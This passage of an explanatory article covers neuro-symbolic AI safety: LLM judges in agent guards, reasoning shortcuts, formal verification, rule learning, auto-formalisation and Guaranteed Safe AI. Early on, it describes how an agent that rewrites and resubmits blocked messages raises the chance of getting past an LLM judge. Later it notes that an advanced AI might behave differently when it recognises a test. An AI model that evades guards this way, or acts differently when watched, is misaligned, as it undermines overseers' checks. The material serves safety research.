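According to the service's manual, the result depends on how well an LLM has translated the text, and a verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables express. In the manual's example, a student writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find this valid. AWS's announcement of the preview, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), made a bolder claim, that such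 tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true of the logic program. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that rewrites the descriptions of variables to make ambiguous translations rarer (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

### When a model decides what counts as harmful

A program can perfectly enforce the rule "never send a harmful message" by blocking every message for which Harmful(message) is true. But if an LLM decides whether that predicate is true, the program guarantees only that the agent never sends a message the LLM has classified as harmful. If the LLM misses 5% of harmful messages, its errors are independent, and the agent writes 20 harmful messages in a year, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

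*Position* (2026), which argues for logical checking of neural systems, makes the same distinction. An LLM may translate a problem into logic, and a sound program can then certify the formal result. If a learned judge gives the final verdict, however, soundness is only probabilistic. The paper adds that even strong learned judges wrongly accept too many answers to keep violations below 1%.

Models with similar training data probably find the same messages difficult, so adding a second judge helps less than it would if the two judges' errors were independent. With independent errors, two judges that each miss 5% of harmful messages would both miss only 0.25%. Each time an agent rewrites a blocked message and resubmits it, the judge has another chance to make a mistake. A designer can limit this risk by capping the number of attempts or by sending the case to a person after the first refusal.

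Some recent systems don't use a learned model to make the final decision about whether an agent may act. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has an LLM translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. A parser checks for contradictions and for rules that have no effect, and a second LLM judges whether the translation preserves the meaning. Both checks happen before the agent runs, and a separate policy engine applies the rules while it works. *LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further and uses a procedure with a machine-checked proof to decide whether a policy permits an action. Like a shield's guarantee, its guarantee covers only the formal policy and assumes that the inputs can be trusted.

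These systems work best with conditions that ordinary software can read directly, such as the amount of a payment, its recipient or whether the user has clicked "approve". A bank could replace "do not make suspicious payments" with "ask the user before paying more than $500 to a new recipient". A program can apply the new rule without an LLM to interpret it, and without error if the payment data is correct. But the rule covers less than the bank meant, because it would allow ten payments of $400 to the same stranger unless the bank also limited the daily total.

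## What if the network's symbols do not mean what the rules assume?

A bank's software takes the amount of a payment directly from the payment data, so the symbol in the rule means what the bank intended. "Red light" and "pedestrian" have no such fixed meaning when a network must recognise them in a camera image. They are *concepts*, symbols whose values a network must read from raw input. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so designers often label only the final answer, such as "stop", and let the rules connect it to the concepts. Training then favours any reading of the images that gives the right answers, even if the concepts are wrong.

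A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when a network satisfies the rules and the training labels using concepts that have the wrong meaning. It is a failure of *symbol grounding*, the link between a symbol in the rules and what it stands for in the world. It can happen even when the rules and labels are all correct.

### A reading and its opposite

The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. One network reads both images, one at a time. Suppose that it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

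| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network reads | Label from those digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

With the inverted reading, the network gets every label right while misreading every digit. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the inverted reading fits every possible pair. The name the designer gives an output does not affect training either. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiment on this task, about half of the networks with independent outputs learned the inverted reading.

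*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example of the same problem, in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should, so it fits the training labels perfectly.

Suppose an ambulance company reuses the network and adds a rule that allows the vehicle to pass red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian is in the road, the network reports a red light and the ambulance drives on. The ambulance would drive on even if the new rule also required the road to be free of pedestrians, because the network has not reported one. The earlier ProbLog edit, which exempted ambulances from the red-light rule with one extra line and no retraining, is safe only if "red" means a red light.

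The car's explanations would be wrong too, since it would give a red light as the reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that the original system is still accurate and still satisfies its rules. A designer who only needs the car to stop correctly under the original rule, on the same kind of roads, can accept the shortcut.

### Counting the possible readings

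Marconato and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the number of shortcuts in a task before any network is trained. A *reading* specifies which combination of concepts the network outputs for each true combination. A reading fits the task if, for every combination in the training data, the rules derive the correct label from the concepts the network outputs. The number of shortcuts is the number of fitting readings the network can learn, minus one for the intended reading.

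In the exclusive-or task, suppose the network looks at both images together and can report any pair of digits for any pair of images. Two of the four possible pairs have the label 0 and two have the label 1, so each true pair has two acceptable reports. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings that fit the labels, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network must read each image separately, it can read the digits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two always lead to the label 0, so they fail on pairs of different digits, and swapping is the only shortcut left.

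The number grows very quickly when many combinations share a label, because M combinations with the same label multiply the number of readings by M^M. For the rule about pedestrians and red lights, three of the four combinations mean "stop", which gives 3³ = 27 readings and 26 shortcuts if the network reads both concepts together. If we add a third concept, "green light", which the rule ignores, six combinations mean "stop" and two mean "go". This gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 readings that fit, and all but one are shortcuts.

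The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every image shows one definite combination of concepts. An image with a light completely hidden by fog breaks this assumption.
- The rules derive exactly one label from each combination. "If the light is red, do not go" fails this condition, because it allows the car either to go or to wait when the light is not red.
- Training reaches a perfect fit on unlimited data, and the labels in that data follow the rules.

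The theorem also counts only readings in which the network always gives the same report for the same combination. A network could instead split its probability between two readings. For methods such as DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, a count of zero rules out these mixed shortcuts too, so a network that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts.

Gaps in the training data create more shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents countrss, a program that counts the possible readings with a model-counting solver. For three digits that are each 0 or 1, it finds 6 readings when the label is "all three are 1" and 24 when the label is the exclusive-or of all three. These totals include the intended reading. The 6 are the possible orders of the three digits. Exclusive-or allows four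 times as many because inverting any two digits leaves the label unchanged. With only one training example, the total for exclusive-or rises to 192, and the total for "all three are 1" rises to 48 if the example's label is positive or 336 if it is negative.

Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth published a simpler test in 2023 for networks that read each object separately. The designer checks whether inputs whose objects all share one concept get a different label for each concept. Exclusive-or fails because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1, while addition passes because the sums are 0 and 2. If a task passes and such inputs occur in the training data, concept errors must approach zero as label errors do. The guarantee is weak because, with two objects, the limit on concept errors shrinks only with the square root of the label errors. Making label errors a hundred times rarer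 therefore lowers the limit by a factor of ten.

### High scores for labels, low scores for concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a set of tasks for measuring shortcuts in trained networks. They score labels and concepts separately by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect system. In one task, a network adds two handwritten digits, but the training data contains only certain pairs, in which both digits are even or both are odd. DeepProbLog scored 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. It used only about half of the available digits to get the sums right. In a task about patterns of coloured shapes, it scored 0.87 on the labels and 0.25 on the concepts.

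A third task, SDD-OIA, uses computer-generated street scenes. Each system must predict which of four actions are allowed, and the rules connect these actions to concepts such as red lights and pedestrians. The researchers then tested the systems with a rule changed to let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the changed rule |
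|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then calculates the answer from them with a learned layer instead of written rules. It had the best concept scores here, but it was the only system trained on concept labels, which covered about 700 images. CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on a large collection of pictures and captions. The last two systems have no explicit concepts, so the researchers extracted them from the networks' internal representations, which adds noise to those scores.

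Every system did worse under the changed rule, as the ambulance example suggests, but concept scores do not fully explain how much worse. The network built on CLIP had the lowest concept score, yet its performance fell the least. The ordinary network had almost the same concept score, and its performance fell the most. The researchers chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the results show how bad the problem can get, but not how often it occurs in ordinary applications.

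### Remedies and their costs

The counting theorem shows how much each remedy helps. The table applies it to the exclusive-or task with two digits, assuming all four pairs occur in the training data.

| Remedy | Shortcuts if the network reads both digits together | Shortcuts if it reads each digit separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 |
| Labelling the digits whenever the pair is 0, 1 | 7 | 0 |
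| Predicting the sum as well | 3 | 0 |
| Reconstructing the images from the concepts | 3 | 1 |

#### Reading objects separately

Separate reading, also called *architectural disentanglement*, removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts without extra labels. It works because a network that receives one digit at a time cannot swap the two digits or let one affect how it reads the other. On a real street, the system first has to find each object, which requires outlines drawn by people or a detection program that makes its own mistakes. Separate reading also does not prevent consistent errors, such as reporting every pedestrian as a red light.

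#### Labelling concepts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the worst case, however, a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concepts correctly and still misclassify the others, so excluding every shortcut requires labels for every combination. With 21 true-or-false concepts, there are about 2.1 million combinations. It takes less work to label a few typical examples of each concept, called *prototypes*, and train the network to classify new images by their similarity to the prototypes. This works only if images of the same concept form clear groups in the network's internal representation. A large pretrained model could also supply the labels, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

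#### Training on several tasks

A network that has to get several tasks right with the same concepts has fewer ways to misread them, but how many remain depends on the tasks. Suppose the training data contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Requiring it to predict the products as well, 20 and 6, excludes this reading. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* claims that only the intended reading then remains, but the network could still swap 4 and 5, which changes neither their sum nor their product. Adding a third task, whether the first digit is larger than the second, excludes the swap. Each new task needs its own labels, however, and designers of real systems may not find a natural task that separates the concepts they care about.

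Editing the rules can have a similar effect. A designer could add a rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever a pedestrian crossed in front of a green light, unless it also failed to report the green light. But designers can't tighten every rule in this way. Making the rule of addition stricter, for example, would change what addition means.

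#### Reconstruction

Another remedy adds a second network that must redraw the image from the concepts the first network outputs. If the first network outputs "4" for both 2 and 5, that output does not show which digit to draw. Reconstruction therefore prevents the first network from merging concepts, but not from swapping them. In the exclusive-or task, the second network learns to draw a 0 for "1" and a 1 for "0". Reconstruction needs no extra labels, but it adds computation to training, and redrawing a whole street scene from a list of concepts is impractical.

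Combining remedies can help, but none of those tested on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images with 21 concepts, prevented all shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* summarises the tests, which covered concept labels, prototypes, labels that a program derives from the rules, and a loss that spreads predictions across the concepts.

#### Reporting uncertainty

BEARS, which Marconato and several co-authors introduced in 2024, is designed to show which concepts are affected by shortcuts, rather than to remove every shortcut. It trains several networks on the same labels, using a loss term that favours differences in the concepts they predict, and then averages their outputs. In the driving example, one network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, so the averaged predictions for both concepts are uncertain. If all the networks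 recognise green lights correctly, the averaged prediction for green lights still has high confidence.

The term that rewards differences is important because networks trained without it can agree by chance. If five networks each independently had an equal chance of learning the correct or the inverted reading of exclusive-or, all five would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, and half of those agreements would be on the wrong reading. Even with the term, agreement between the networks does not prove that a concept is right.

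According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, five to ten networks are enough for BEARS in practice, and it indicated unreliable concepts better than other methods of estimating uncertainty. Annotators can label the most uncertain concepts first, which reduces the number of labels needed. BEARS does require training several networks, while neurosymbolic diffusion models serve the same purpose with only one.

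### Do the rules allow only one reading?

A designer may care more about whether a shortcut exists, and which one, than about how many there are. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a logic solver to look for a shortcut. They give the solver the task's constraints, exclude the intended reading and have it search for another. If the solver proves that there is none, the constraints allow only the intended reading. Otherwise it returns a wrong reading that the designer can inspect.

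In their introductory example, a network has to recognise the digits 0 to 3. The only constraints are that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the images of 1 and 2 do too. Even if each image must get a different digit, eight readings satisfy both constraints. Telling the system which image shows a 1 leaves two readings, because 0 and 3 can still be swapped. Identifying the 0 as well leaves only the intended one.

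Takemura and colleagues prove that, for constraints to fix the meanings of a network's symbols, it is necessary but not sufficient that swapping any two concepts violates them. Suppose the only rule about traffic lights is that they change from red to green, from green to amber and from amber back to red. Swapping any two colours breaks this order. But a network that calls red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" preserves it, and a car that relied on this network would drive through red lights. One labelled image of a red light would exclude this reading.

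The table gives the number of wrong readings for some of the tasks they analysed. The last column counts only *one-to-one* readings, which never merge two concepts.

| Task | All wrong readings | One-to-one wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two digits | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of selected pairs of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
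| Driving (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Most of their theory assumes one-to-one readings, which can make a task look safer than it is. In the second row, the training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The last column leaves out this reading because it gives 2 and 4 the same value, but nothing in DeepProbLog prevents a network from learning it. The first column is therefore the safer guide.

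The numbers for driving have a different weakness. The solver stopped at 10,000 readings, and for the driving and shape tasks it was given only two to eight artificial examples instead of the full training data. More examples can only rule out readings, never add them, so a result of zero also holds for the full dataset, but a result of 10,000 might shrink considerably.

Deciding whether the constraints allow only the intended reading is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but in these tests the solver needed about half a second or less per task. Removing the wrong readings was sometimes harder. A program did this by repeatedly finding a wrong reading and specifying the meaning of one symbol on which it differed from the intended reading. Specifying one symbol was enough for exclusive-or, but BDD-OIA required all 21, one for every concept, so the designer had to define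 them all by hand and the rules did nothing to narrow down their meanings.

On SDD-OIA the program failed even after 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues relate this to a proof that finding the smallest set of fixes is NP-hard. That result doesn't fully explain the failure, because each round should fix a new symbol, and fixing all 21 leaves only the intended reading.

### Proving that a network obeys a rule

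Instead of relying on testing, an engineer can try to verify a trained network formally. A verifier translates the network into logical and arithmetical formulas and tries to prove that a property holds for every input. The engineer might want to prove that "if a pedestrian is in the road, the car stops". But the property must be stated in terms of the network's inputs, which are pixel values or *embeddings* (lists of numbers that another network has calculated from the image), and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those inputs that show a pedestrian. The developers of Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of neural networks, call this the *embedding gap*.

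If the inputs are physical measurements, the gap is small. For a network that receives the distance to the stop line and the car's speed, the engineer may only have to convert the units. For camera images, the usual approach is to take a photograph of a pedestrian and prove that the car stops for every image in which no pixel differs from it by more than a small amount. This property is precise, but it covers only tiny changes to one photograph, not a different pedestrian or the same one a step further to the left.

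*Neuro-symbolic verification* covers more inputs by using a second network, a detector, to define the concept. The property becomes "for every input that the detector classifies as a pedestrian, the controller outputs 'stop'". The verifier translates both networks into formulas and checks them together. A proof covers every image that the detector classifies as a pedestrian, including images nobody has photographed.

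However, the proof is about the detector's output, so a reasoning shortcut can make it worthless. If the detector reports every pedestrian as a red light and never reports a pedestrian, the property's condition is never met, and the verifier would certify even a controller that never stops. The verifier can also raise false alarms. Because it checks every possible input, it may find a pattern of random noise that no camera would ever record, but that the detector classifies as a pedestrian and the controller ignores.

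Network size is another limit. Large language models are already too big to verify, and here the verifier has to analyse two networks at once. Even with a complete proof, the engineer has to test the detector on images with concept labels. If the detector recognises 98% of the pedestrians in those images, the proof guarantees that the car stops for them, but it guarantees nothing about the other 2%.

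## Where do the rules come from, and how can they be checked?

Every method so far starts from rules that somebody has already written. A designer can get these rules from experts, learn them from data, or have a language model translate them from ordinary text.

Experts usually know how a system should behave, but putting that knowledge into logic is slow and easy to get wrong. The volunteers who described the University of Washington's computer science department wrote formulas that contradicted one another. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, needed reliable formulas for 18 tasks. For 17 of them, two researchers wrote the formulas independently and compared the results. A separate program then tested each formula, using every possible combination of values when there were few enough to try them all.

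### Learning rules from data

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) learns rules from examples. The designer supplies background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The program looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one. Many ILP programs start with a rule that has no conditions and add conditions until the rule no longer implies any negative examples.

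Suppose a car company has records of 100 approaches to junctions. The driver stopped in 40 cases and drove on in 60, and the program has to learn when drivers stop. It starts with "drivers always stop" and tries adding different conditions:

| Condition | Stops covered | Other cases covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 60 | – |
| the light is red | 38 | 6 | 42.2 |
| it is daytime | 38 | 40 | 10.8 |
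| it is raining | 12 | 18 | 0 |

The score comes from FOIL, an ILP program from 1990. It is the number of stops still covered times the increase in log₂ of the proportion of covered cases that are stops. For "red", this is 38 × (log₂(38/44) − log₂(40/100)) = 42.2. Rain scores 0 because drivers stopped in 40% of cases whether or not it was raining.

The program therefore adds "red". The six remaining exceptions all happened at night, so it also adds "daytime", which leaves 36 stops and no exceptions. It then sets those 36 aside and repeats the search for the other four. The result could be:

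```
stops(X) :- red(X), daytime(X).
stops(X) :- pedestrian(X).
stops(X) :- red(X), police_car(X).
```

The program found the third clause because drivers stopped at only two red lights at night, and a police car was in view both times. All three clauses fit the records perfectly, but a car that followed them would run red lights at night whenever no pedestrian or police car was there.

*Structure learning* for Markov logic networks is a similar search that tolerates exceptions. The program changes one clause at a time, relearns the weights, and keeps the change if it makes the data sufficiently more probable. With these records, "if the light is red, stop" gets a weight of ln(38/6) = 1.85, and the log-likelihood of the drivers' behaviour at the 44 red lights is −17.5. Adding a clause about night-time can raise this to about −4.5, so the program would probably keep it. The resulting model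 would also predict that drivers run red lights at night. Learned clauses can be poor even as descriptions. In the university experiment, adding clauses learned from the data made the predictions worse.

To learn what drivers ought to do, a program needs examples that somebody has judged. If a traffic expert marks the six night cases as "should have stopped", the condition "red" covers 44 positive examples and no negative ones, and the program returns the intended rule. That rule may still be wrong for situations missing from the records, such as an ambulance on an emergency call.

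#### How rule learning compares with deep learning

An engineer could also train a neural network on the same records. The two approaches differ in several ways that matter for safety:

| | Inductive logic programming | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing a known rule | The designer adds it to the background knowledge, and a strict learner rejects clauses that contradict it | The designer usually adds a penalty to the loss, or a constraint layer for some kinds of rules |
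| Controlling what the system can learn | The designer chooses the predicates and limits the length of clauses | The designer chooses the architecture, but nobody fully understands which solutions training prefers |
| Changes to the input | Renaming a predicate has no effect, but changing one label can produce a different program | Small random changes often have little effect, but deliberately chosen ones can reverse an output |
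| Proving a property | Hard in the worst case, but often quick for short programs | Hard in the worst case, and impractical for large networks |
| Correcting a mistake | An engineer can edit or delete a clause | Retraining can have side effects |
| Understanding the result | People can read the clauses, although predicates that the program invented may be obscure | People need separate methods to interpret the network |

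For the junction records, the company could delete the clause about police cars, or leave "police car" out of the permitted predicates. It could also add "drivers must stop at red lights" to the background knowledge, but this guarantees that the learned program obeys the rule only if the learner requires consistency. Learners that tolerate errors in the data, and many probabilistic ones, may still return a program that breaks the rule.

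ILP's main weakness is that it needs data already in symbolic form. A neural network first has to convert camera images into symbols and can misidentify the concepts, and much of the advantage in the table then disappears. Deep learning is also far more accurate on most tasks. A more promising use of ILP is to draft a specification from judged examples. People can then correct the draft before applying it to another system.

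### Translating text with a language model

*Auto-formalisation* is the translation of natural-language text into formal logic by a language model. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether it can supply rules for neuro-symbolic systems. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the rules and a list of variables with their meanings.
2. It writes the rules in one of five formats, including Python code and a standard input format for logic solvers.
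3. A program converts the result into clauses. If it finds a syntax error, it returns the error message to the language model for correction.
4. The program compiles the clauses into a circuit for a semantic probabilistic layer or a semantic loss.

The researchers measured errors by using model counting to compare the combinations of values that the generated formula and the experts' formula permit. Suppose the intended rule is "if the light is red, do not go". The formula "never go" is too *strict*, because it also forbids going when the light is not red. A formula that permits everything is too *permissive*. The reversed rule, "if the car goes, the light is red", makes both kinds of error, and the researchers call such formulas *incomparable* with the original.

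The table shows average results on the 18 tasks when the language models received detailed descriptions. F1 is 1 if the two formulas permit the same combinations.

| Language model | F1 | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.71 | 3.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 0.66 | 14.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.37 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.04 | 55.6% |

These are all open-weight models with at most 117 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models would probably do better. Detailed task descriptions raised the average F1 across all the models from 0.33 to 0.46. With these descriptions, models scored 0.58 when they wrote code for CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, but only 0.36 when they wrote the solver's format directly.

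The researchers then chose the best settings and trained predictors with the generated formulas. Gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of them had exactly the same meaning as the experts' formulas. Olmo3-32b-think produced 12 usable formulas, 11 of them correct, and qwen3-8b produced 11, of which 10 were correct. On average, the predictors were nearly as accurate as those trained with the experts' formulas.

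None of the three models correctly translated the 243 requirements of ROAD-R, the driving dataset. Two produced nothing usable, and gpt-oss-120b's version permitted some forbidden combinations and excluded some valid ones. With that version, the predictor's F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The faulty formula may not be the cause, because F1 fell by as much on another task where the two formulas were equivalent.

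A formula that is too strict is more dangerous for accuracy than one that is too permissive, because a layer that enforces it can never produce the valid outputs it excludes. If a formula permits invalid outputs, the network can still learn from labelled examples to avoid them. On a path-finding task, gpt-oss-120b's formula permitted 75% more combinations than it should have, but F1 fell by only 0.03. For a safety rule, being too permissive is more dangerous, because nothing then prevents the forbidden output in situations unlike the training data.

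The experiment also leaves out a step, because the language models received a complete list of variables. Someone who starts with a highway code first has to decide which variables the rules need, and so do the agent guards that extract rules from policy documents.

### What a solver can check

Once the rules are in a formal language, a logic solver can find several kinds of mistakes, whoever or whatever wrote them.

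A set of rules is *consistent* if the rules can all be true together. Consider "stop at a red light" and "do not stop on a railway crossing":

Red ⇒ Stop
OnCrossing ⇒ ¬Stop

A solver finds these rules consistent because both can be true, for example when the car stops at a red light and is not on a crossing. But if the car is on a crossing and the light ahead is red, no action satisfies both. The designer should therefore also have the solver look for situations in which every action breaks a rule.

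A rule is *redundant* if the other rules already imply it. To test this, the solver looks for a case that satisfies the other rules but breaks this one. "Do not go if the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing" is redundant next to "do not go if the light is red", because any case that breaks the longer rule also breaks the shorter one. Deleting the longer rule changes nothing at first. But if the designer later exempts ambulances from the shorter rule, the deleted rule is no longer there to stop them when a pedestrian is crossing. In a Markov logic network, even a redundant soft rule affects the probabilities, because it adds its own weight.

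*Coverage* means that the rules give an answer in every situation. Bortolotti and colleagues use a shorter version of the expert rules for BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset. In this version, the car must stop if there is a red light, a traffic sign or one of four kinds of obstacle. Otherwise, it may move forward if the light is green, the road is clear or it is following traffic. These nine concepts have 2⁹ = 512 true-or-false combinations. The rules permit neither stopping nor moving forward in exactly one, where all nine are false. Defining "the road is clear" as "there is no obstacle" would close this gap.

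A solver can check coverage only for situations that the variables can describe. The nine concepts don't include a police officer directing traffic, so no test of these rules can reveal that they omit this case.

### What a solver cannot check

*Fidelity* means that the formal rules express what their author intended. The introductory example in Bortolotti and colleagues' paper is a rule that a car "can move forward" when the light is green and the road is clear. They write it as (Green ∧ Clear) ⇒ Forward. This formula requires the car to move, although the text only permits it. It also lets the car move on red. If the intention was that the car may move only when the light is green and the road is clear, the formula should be Forward ⇒ (Green ∧ Clear):

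| Situation | Action | Their formula | Reversed formula | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green and clear | move | permitted | permitted | 1 |
| green and clear | wait | forbidden | permitted | 1 |
| not green, or not clear | move | permitted | forbidden | 3 |
| not green, or not clear | wait | permitted | permitted | 3 |

Both formulas are consistent and neither is redundant. A solver can list the four combinations on which they disagree, but it can't determine which formula the author meant. The auto-formalisation experiment doesn't avoid this problem, because it scored each generated formula against one that experts had already written, and a company that needs a language model to write its rules has no such formula.

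Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses *verification* for whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* for whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. Solvers help with validation indirectly by finding concrete cases for people to judge. "May the car wait when the light is green and the road is clear?" is a much easier question than whether a formula is right. A person could judge all eight combinations in the table, but not the 2.2 trillion sets of labels in ROAD-R.

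### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using formal specifications for the most powerful AI systems. Each system would have three components. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a bound that people can check. The classical shield for the simplified car is a small example. Its specification forbids crossing the line on red, its world model lists what can happen after each action, and its verifier is a program that solves the safety game.

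Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot give enough assurance, because conditions can change after the test. Other drivers, for example, may start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars. An advanced AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

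They acknowledge that specifications are difficult to write. For example, the rule "Never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human" requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Researchers have proposed theoretical definitions of both, and designers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, in case one is inadequate.

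#### The critics

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the program, but they had no proof that the rover would land. He cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

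He considers the most serious threats even harder to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require an accurate simulation of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Some kinds of harm are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule that forbids only false content would miss some misinformation.

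Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. He supports using AI to build formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

#### The replies

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a stronger proposal than its supporters made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but it does not cover harmful sequences not on the list.

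Dickson also describes the supporters as seeking failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition includes upper limits on the probability of harm. Their world model can also be *conservative* (including everything that could happen and perhaps more) rather than exact.

However, conservative models can restrict what a system is able to do. Suppose a pedestrian could run out at 3 metres per second from behind a parked car, one metre from the path of a self-driving car. The pedestrian would reach that path in a third of a second. To be certain of stopping by then, the self-driving car could drive at only about 10 km/h, even with instant reactions and strong brakes (8 m/s²). If the designer assumes that nobody runs out, the car can drive faster, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who does. A limit on the probability of a collision is a compromise between these options, but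 it depends on an estimate of how often people run out. Designers therefore need a model that is broad enough to be true but still permits useful behaviour. This is often possible in software, but for human bodies and societies, the critics have the stronger case at present.

Other supporters expect AI itself to make proofs much easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. A program extracted the network's method as Python code, and his team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. It also avoids the problem of fidelity, because mathematicians already have an exact definition of addition.

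### The British programmes

The largest test of these ideas in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

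The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), AI was advancing so fast that improving the programme's tools made more sense than paying for specialised AI systems. ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director and that he had become a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple discusses his turn towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, as part of a path to aligned AI.

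The programme now has £59 million and is focusing first on cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while another team attacks the results. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the main object to model is itself a program. Ammann cites an American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks, including attacks on a manned helicopter. The plan is to move on to energy networks, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve, although the programme ends in late 2027.

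Ammann expects that, as AI agents produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so they can judge whether a specification matches what they meant.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) addresses the same problem in *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project. AISI calls for ways to formalise natural-language claims step by step and to resolve ambiguous definitions with the user. It notes that more reliable translation between natural and formal language could extend Safeguarded AI to problems that nobody can yet fully formalise.

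## What do these methods offer over purely neural ones?

Formal rules take a lot of work to write and check. Designers who use an LLM can often avoid that work by describing the behaviour they want in ordinary language and training the model to follow the description.

### Written instructions instead of formal rules

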